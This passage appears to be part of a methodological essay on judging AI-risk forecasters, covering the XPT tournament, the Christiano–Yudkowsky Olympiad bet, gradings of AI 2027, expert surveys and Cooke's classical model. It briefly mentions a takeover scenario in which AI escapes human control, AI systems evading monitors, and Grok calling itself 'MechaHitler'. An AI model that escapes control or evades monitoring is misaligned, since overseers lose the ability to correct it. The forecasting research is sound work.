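The XPT data make a strong link between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk unlikely. They do not rule out a weak link, but that would only slightly favor either the superforecasters or the experts. If estimates of AI risk vary so widely that one standard deviation is a factor of ten, then with a correlation of 0.2, forecasters one standard deviation more skilled than average would typically give a risk that differs from the average forecaster's by a factor of about 1.6 (10^0.2). The superforecasters' and experts' medians for extinction differ by a factor of eight.

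The overall score also combines different subjects. A participant who expected rapid progress everywhere would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones, so accuracy on AI alone could be related to beliefs about AI risk even though overall accuracy is not. That relationship would be hard to detect because there were so few AI questions and they were so closely connected.

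More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do about as well as people at most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent, though only five experts answered. The Bayes factor will be 9 in the experts' favor if Bostrom has said so and 1.09 in the superforecasters' favor if he hasn't.

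### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Two prominent figures in AI safety, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, had recorded their own odds on the Olympiad. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expected a more sudden change. To test their views against each other, they chose to predict whether an AI would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky's at 16 percent.

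Their forecasts can be compared with the XPT's, although the terms differed. A trader on the prediction market Manifold also commented that his bet had just lowered the market's probability on a similar question from 58 to 40 percent.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | −3.8 |
| Christiano | 8% | −2.5 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | −2.5 |
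| Yudkowsky | 16% | −1.8 |
| Manifold, after the trader's bet | 40% | −0.9 |

Christiano agreed in advance that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. A reader objected that doubling was far too much for a question neither man had thought much about, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely accepted this and moved the recommendation to a footnote. The objection was reasonable, because a quick guess may have little to do with the forecaster's view of the world.

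Google and OpenAI each had a model that solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A slightly different choice of problems could have reversed the result. Christiano had also given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 none did. Some readers doubted that the companies' announcements met the exact terms of the bet.

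Christiano wrote beforehand that an AI winning Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. The two men could not find another clear disagreement that would be settled before AI became powerful enough to end the argument, so this is the only result on which their forecasts can be compared.

### Yudkowsky's older predictions

Garfinkel (2022) looks at older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argues that people should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the opinion of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

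Yudkowsky guessed in 1999, when he was about 20, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in "a basement" with modest computing power finding a key insight and writing an AI that would improve itself explosively. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated data. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the following decade better, since huge quantities of both have driven AI progress, although Hanson did not foresee deep learning either.

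Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad predictions and that a complete review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Some readers complained that the title nevertheless promised a balanced assessment. Another replied that people who break new ground will always have mixed records. That point gives good reason to read Yudkowsky for his arguments but much less reason to adopt his probabilities. Yudkowsky maintains that he came out of his debate with Hanson better than Hanson did, and that his early judgment that AGI would matter has held up well.

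Yudkowsky and Hanson didn't attach probabilities to most of what they said in their 2008 debate, so nobody can score it. Garfinkel seems right on the points he raises about computing power. Yudkowsky's early failed predictions are relevant to his present view because he was also confident then that an imminent technology would probably kill everyone. But a list of one person's worst forecasts can't show whether his record is worse than other people's. That would require sampling each person's dated predictions without first looking at how they turned out.

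### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He graded it in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The story predicted growing excitement about chatbots in 2023, training runs costing more than $100 million, and American restrictions on selling chips to China. It also predicted that by 2025 developers would focus more on letting models work longer before answering than on making them bigger, and that AI assistants would mature in 2026.

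The story was wrong about the chip shortage, which Kokotajlo expected to ease in 2024, and about how fast companies could build new chip factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the story also put the chip restrictions in mid-2024 instead of late 2022, and expected AI to match people at the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, still introduced the record with "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario.

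It is impressive that Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026 resembled that year at all. But the story gave no probabilities, and he did not expect every part to come true, so graders have to decide how much each hit or miss should count.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, made numerical predictions that are easier to check. In it, AI automates coding during 2027, reaches superintelligence by the end of the year, and becomes able to take control from humanity. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that by early 2026 real-world progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

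The biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In the scenario, scores rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, that range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

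The 65 percent figure depends on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. A mistake in the group's published graph also mattered. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 66 percent as fast as the graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as the group's model implied.

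The grades improved during 2026. *Second Thoughts* (2026) included a reply from the project's side that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation was roughly back on trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. An outside assessment from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), classified 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and the other 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51 percent of all predictions, or 87 percent of those with a verdict, but ten of the 27 successes were only on track.

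All these grades cover the least controversial part of the scenario. Many people who think *AI 2027* is wrong about the ending would have accepted much of what it predicted for 2025. The part in which AI speeds up its own development and then escapes control has not yet been tested. A grade of 65 or 90 percent measures how fast events are moving toward the point where the scenario becomes disputed.

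*Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, found similarly mixed results. Aschenbrenner had predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, three were on track by mid-2026, two were open and two were too early to grade. The remaining prediction, that models anyone can download would stop being competitive, was clearly wrong.

### Hundreds of forecasters on the same questions

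A survey run by the AI Digest, an AI education project, allows a fairer comparison, because 421 people forecast the same results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
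| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well but were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though most expected unusually rapid progress. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

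Those who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not significant. As in the XPT, people's beliefs about the long run revealed little about who would be accurate in the short run. Too few skeptics of AI risk took part for the survey to show much about them.

The rankings give some evidence about individuals. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, and his colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. The group named only staff who agreed to it, so colleagues with worse results may be missing. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench and Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected faster progress than occurred. One year of closely related questions is a short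 record, but it is better evidence of skill than a scenario graded by its own writers.

### Skeptics' dates and bets

Some skeptics of rapid AI progress have also made predictions with dates. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a safer bet, which still has a year to run. He bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would not manage eight out of ten difficult feats, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000, so Brundage needed to be more than 90 percent sure of winning to expect a profit.

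*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), at odds of 5 to 1 against a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt bet on a crash, which required two of three conditions, including OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was earning at more than ten times that rate, so Remmelt will almost certainly lose. Taking the bet at these odds implies only that Remmelt put the chance of a crash above one in six and Marcus put it lower. If Remmelt's estimate was 30 percent and Marcus's was 5 percent, the absence of a crash would favor Marcus by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4.

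According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected in 2025 that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had matched superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) disputes the part of this finding based on prediction-market questions, where forecasters are given the market price. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of entrants. Matching superforecasters on those questions may take little more than staying close to the price. Even so, Cowen's forecast already looks much better than Silver's.

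People who follow AI closely have made the same kind of error. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author had been 80 percent confident that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old during 2026. By June, one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. One miss at 80 percent confidence is weak evidence about calibration, but the errors by Caplan, Silver and the XPT's superforecasters were all in the same direction.

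### Expert panels and surveys

The people in these bets are not a representative sample of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a larger project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. They are a different group from the experts in the XPT, many of whom worked on catastrophic risks.

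In August and September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The experts' median forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so this question can't show which group to trust. It is more useful for comparing individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance of a solution by 2030, and another quarter gave at most 10 percent. A solution by then would favor the first quarter over the second by a Bayes factor of at least 5. Some of the low forecasts rested on the rules of the prize, which require at least two years between publication and any award, so those experts could have expected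 rapid mathematical progress and still given a low probability. Others argued that current AI could not produce the necessary new ideas, so the outcome does test their view of AI.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus had been somewhat bolder. According to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the median forecast among 225 of them in late 2024 was a 40 percent chance that AI would solve the next of the problems. On a stricter question about AI working independently, Metaculus (2024) shows a median date of December 2033, from only 14 forecasters.

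LEAP's panel seems to have been too cautious in forecasting a measure from METR. The measure estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8 METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had therefore risen in 18 days by more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year.

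In the same survey, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts did, whereas in the XPT they had expected slower progress. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts, and their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050. Since the summer of 2025, they had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. The XPT's AI results therefore support what its experts believed in 2022, but they are weak evidence about which group will forecast AI better now.

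Some of LEAP's numbers are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented 23 percent as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Commenters noticed that the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario, and the institute corrected the wording. A forecaster who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the scenario could give that answer while thinking it had no chance of coming true.

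Surveys of AI researchers show how unstable such dates are. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50 percent date was 2116. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5 percent, and no milestone so far has tested that estimate.

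*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that during 2025 nearly all the forecasters it covers moved to later dates for AGI, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones. An evaluator has to score the forecasts people made before the outcome was known, because many will have since updated their views to match it.

### Forecasts of harm

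Most of these results concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. Another milestone, whether a model could help someone do serious damage, is closer to actual harm and still easier to score than a catastrophe.

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for a rise in the cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65 percent for the same rise in the rating for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it, which can happen when a question depends on a company's own ratings.

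On weapons, many forecasters doubted that AI would help experts invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters had not expected that.

Biologists also underestimated how soon AI would reach a milestone. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but testing showed that an OpenAI model did it in April 2025, a few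 months after they answered.

By their own estimates, the experts should have immediately raised the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. They also estimated that controls on AI models, together with screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent. But the 1.5 percent is an untested forecast. Experts who imagined AI gaining this ability in the 2030s may have pictured a model that was also better at other things, and might have given a lower number for the model that actually gained it. Waiting won't soon show which estimate is closer, since ten years without such an epidemic would favor 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by a factor of only 1.13.

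Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would be good at hacking. According to a tracker of *AI 2027*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario expected AI to have such skills. The tracker's author concludes that risks are arriving earlier than the general capabilities that were supposed to produce them. This counts in favor of people who worried about dangerous capabilities, but a model's ability to find flaws does not measure the damage people do with it.

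Predictions of actual damage have done worse. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI propaganda becomes so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate internets. That didn't happen, and he told Collier that he was probably wrong. He thinks the influence of automated accounts is hard to measure, though, because the people who run them don't publish their results. *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction by predicting that by late 2025 chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this only as a possible counterexample because users' prompts were partly responsible.

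## Testing forecasters on questions with known answers

The AI milestones that have resolved so far came in clusters and amount to only a few separate surprises. Evaluators can get evidence sooner by asking forecasters questions whose answers the evaluators already know or will soon learn. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for doing this, now known as the classical model, for cases where experts disagree and nobody can check the real question in time. According to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), European and American authorities applied it to nuclear safety in the 1990s. Scientists also relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea.

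### How Cooke's classical model works

Experts answer target questions, such as how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100, along with test questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or will before the study ends. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes. One of its thirteen test questions was about the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, a figure the US government had not yet published.

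For each question, experts give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If an expert is well calibrated, about one answer in ten test questions should fall outside the range from low to high, and the rest should be split about evenly above and below the medians.

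The calibration score measures how far an expert departs from this pattern. Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of answers that fell in each interval, *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares, and *N* the number of questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives the statistic as

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)].

If one answer falls in each outer interval and four in each inner one, this is 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89. The analyst compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large the statistic tends to get by luck. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Some examples for ten questions are:

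| Answers in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. The expert in the third row gave ranges of about the right width but guessed too low every time. The chi-square distribution is only an approximation with so few questions, but the good and bad patterns differ far too much for that to matter.

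An expert could protect their calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst calculates the fractions, *r*₁ to *r*₄, of the whole plausible range that the expert's four intervals cover. The score on one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals. For a quantity that could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who halves the width by answering 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

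An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 gave wider ranges than the one with a score of 0.002. Their products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so the first expert gets about 220 times as much weight on the target question. Calibration affects the weights most because experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands or more, while their information scores usually differ by a factor of about three. Analysts also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

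In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and two of the nine experts received all the weight. The weighted forecast had about the same medians as a simple average of all nine experts' forecasts, but the simple average had ranges that were 34 percent wider.

### How much the weights improve forecasts

Credentials are a poor guide to calibration on test questions. In 49 studies conducted since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05 for calibration. Most studies still included one or two experts who did well, so an analyst would gain a lot by identifying them in advance.

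It is harder to tell whether performance weights identify the better forecasters. Weights fitted to a set of questions will nearly always improve the forecast on those same questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce at least 9 wins about 21 percent of the time.

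Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question biases the weights against its correct answer, because experts who did badly on it now look better. He later illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and another gives 20 percent. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as good, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 32 percent. Removing a head does the same to the forecast for heads, so the combined forecast always leans away from the removed result. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that equal weights would.

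The reply is right that Clemen's test exaggerates the loss from setting weights with too little evidence, but there is still a loss. A new toss would go against the tilt only half the time, so over ten new tosses the same weights would roughly halve the probability instead of dividing it by a hundred.

Later tests held back larger groups of questions. Cooke split the questions in half in 13 studies and used each half to predict the other. In *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance* (2014), Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split in 62 studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke used 80 percent of the questions in 33 newer studies to set the weights and tested them on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended that test to 49 studies.

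| Questions kept back for testing | Comparisons | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Half | 26 | 20 |
| Every possible split | 62 | 45 |
| One fifth, 33 studies | 33 | 26 |
| One fifth, 49 studies | 49 | 42 |

The last two rows overlap, but 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the weights made no difference. The typical gain over equal weights in those studies was 63 percent, measured by the product of calibration and information. That measure favors the weights, since analysts choose them to maximize the same product. On new questions, the weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54), but they scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower.

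The distance between the median forecast and the truth is a more neutral measure. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weights improved it by 65 percent compared with simply averaging the experts' medians, and that averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved it by 46 percent. These percentages are ratios of errors. Averaging the medians gave an error 1.65 times as large as performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions did, so the two methods reduced the error by 39 and 32 percent. The error with performance weights is therefore only about 12 percent smaller than an analyst would get by asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions equally. This comparison includes the questions used to set the weights, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

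However, the differences between experts are real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three such studies.

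The weight given to an expert can depend on which test questions the analysts happened to ask. A 2018 study of ice sheets tested 20 experts on 16 questions. When the analysts calculated the weights using every possible group of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight with some groups and all of it with others.

People also disagree more fundamentally about what makes a good forecaster. Cooke imagines two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using every probability from 5 to 95 percent equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it rains every time the forecast is above 50 percent and never when it is below. The second has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, but Cooke considers the second wildly inaccurate because events given a 55 percent chance should not always happen.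 Most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would surely prefer the second forecaster. Cooke's score is better for finding people whose stated probabilities can go directly into a risk calculation. Nuclear regulators need such probabilities, and users of extinction forecasts usually want them too.

### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Good test questions resemble the forecasts being judged. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field. For AI, an evaluator could ask about safety tests that a company has run but not published, or about how many of last year's reported incidents involved a system evading its monitors. The evaluator could also ask about the result of an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly give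 some novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do than the others at a task such as hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, suggests comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of such trials, since the catastrophes the model describes have never happened.

These questions cover the early steps toward a catastrophe, but the skeptics and worried forecasters in the 22-person project disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Evaluators have no known answers about that period. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgment is inappropriate where a field has no related measurements, and give the behavior of a god as an example. Forecasts about an AI far more capable than people are close to this case. Questions about how companies and governments responded to past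 warnings would test part of the disagreement, because the skeptics expect people to stop a dangerous system in time.

The usual format is also too coarse for rare events. It can be used to check whether 5 percent tails are really 5 percent, but the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent both lie inside such a tail. Asking for a value with only a 1 percent chance of being exceeded wouldn't help much with ten questions. An expert whose values really had a 1 percent chance of being exceeded would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none exceeded, and an expert whose values had a 3 percent chance would still have a 74 percent chance of the same result. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need a large set of unlikely events, and this requirement makes any test of small probabilities difficult.

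Researchers have begun to use test questions in work on AI risk, though the clearest example tests AI models instead of people. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had panels of language models estimate how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each estimate, they hid one known result and showed the panel the others. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the visible results. But the simulated panelists' ranges contained the true result only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

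Lorenz and Fritz also asked how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of varying ability, a question with no known answer. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one panel of human experts by 5 percentage points on average, while Opus 4.1's differed by 13 points, mostly because they were higher. A second human panel's estimates differed from the first panel's by 17 points. The two models had done about equally well on the benchmark questions, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either one's estimates of the risk.

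### Signs of skill without a record

Reputation is the most common substitute for a track record, but it is a poor guide to performance. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which experts gave higher ratings to colleagues with more years of experience and more publications, but the ratings did not match how well those colleagues performed. When another study weighted experts by how often other scientists cited them, the combined forecasts sometimes had unacceptably low calibration scores.

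Tests of reasoning are more useful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Mark Himmelstein, Pavel Atanasov and David Budescu, examined two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that intelligence, measured beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute has since developed a short Forecasting Proficiency Test for people with no forecasting record.

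A modest correlation between a test and accuracy helps more with choosing a large team than with choosing between two people. If both measures are normally distributed and their correlation is *r*, the chance that the higher-scoring of two people is also the more accurate is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π:

| Correlation between test and accuracy | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 55% |
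| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

These tests predict accuracy on questions that resolve soon. If a test correlated at 0.3 with short-run accuracy, and short-run accuracy correlated at 0.5 with long-run accuracy, the test would correlate at only 0.15 with long-run accuracy, assuming no other connection between them. An evaluator using it to pick the forecaster with better long-run accuracy from a pair would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test would also add little to what evaluators know about superforecasters, who already have long track records. It may be most useful for domain experts, many of whom have never had their forecasts scored.

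### Consistency tests

Evaluators can also check whether a forecaster's answers fit together, without knowing any outcome. One such check compares yearly risk with risk over a longer period. If the risk is *r* in each year, given survival until then, the risk over *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over a century. A forecaster who gives 1 percent a year and 10 percent for the century is being inconsistent, unless they expect the annual risk to fall sharply.

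The formula can also make consistent answers look inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The risk for next year is 1 percent, but the risk for the century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43 percent, because each year of survival makes it more likely that the yearly risk is zero. Before calling the answers inconsistent, an evaluator should therefore ask what yearly risk the forecaster would expect after fifty safe years.

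Probabilities of related events also have to be consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100 percent. If a forecaster gives each 60 percent, the two Brier penalties will total 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²) whether or not the event happens. Giving each 50 percent would always total 0.50, so an evaluator can tell that the first pair of forecasts is worse without waiting for the outcome.

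This kind of check raises questions about a large recent survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming organizations take no further precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the total could be much lower, though not below the 21.5 percent that the experts gave to dangerous AI capabilities alone. Asking each expert for the total would show whether they meant anything close to 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

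Some inconsistencies are easier to spot. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware criminals. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answers for AI systems of very different ability.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for forecasters who revise their estimates over time. If a forecaster's probability is *p*, they measure the remaining uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For anyone who updates correctly,

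expected movement = starting uncertainty − expected final uncertainty.

The expected squared change in a forecaster's estimate should equal the expected fall in uncertainty, because possible later estimates have to average out to today's. A forecaster at 20 percent might expect to move to 10 or 30 percent with equal chances. The squared change is 0.01 either way. Uncertainty, measured as the estimate times one minus the estimate, starts at 0.16 and ends at 0.09 or 0.21, which average 0.15, so it is also expected to fall by 0.01. Forecasters whose estimates swing back and forth without becoming more certain have probably overreacted to the news. Those who become very confident with hardly any movement must have gotten their confidence from something other than the evidence.

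Suppose a forecaster starts at 10 percent, then goes up to 30 and back down five times. The total movement is ten times 0.04, or 0.40, while the starting uncertainty was only 0.09. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because the rule is about averages, and a forecaster who updates correctly could have movement that large up to 22 percent of the time (0.09/0.40). An evaluator needs several such histories before drawing a firm conclusion. In 2025 many forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, which may be a sign of overreaction. But this is only one reversal, and since the forecasters were all reacting to the same news, their histories together count as little more than one.

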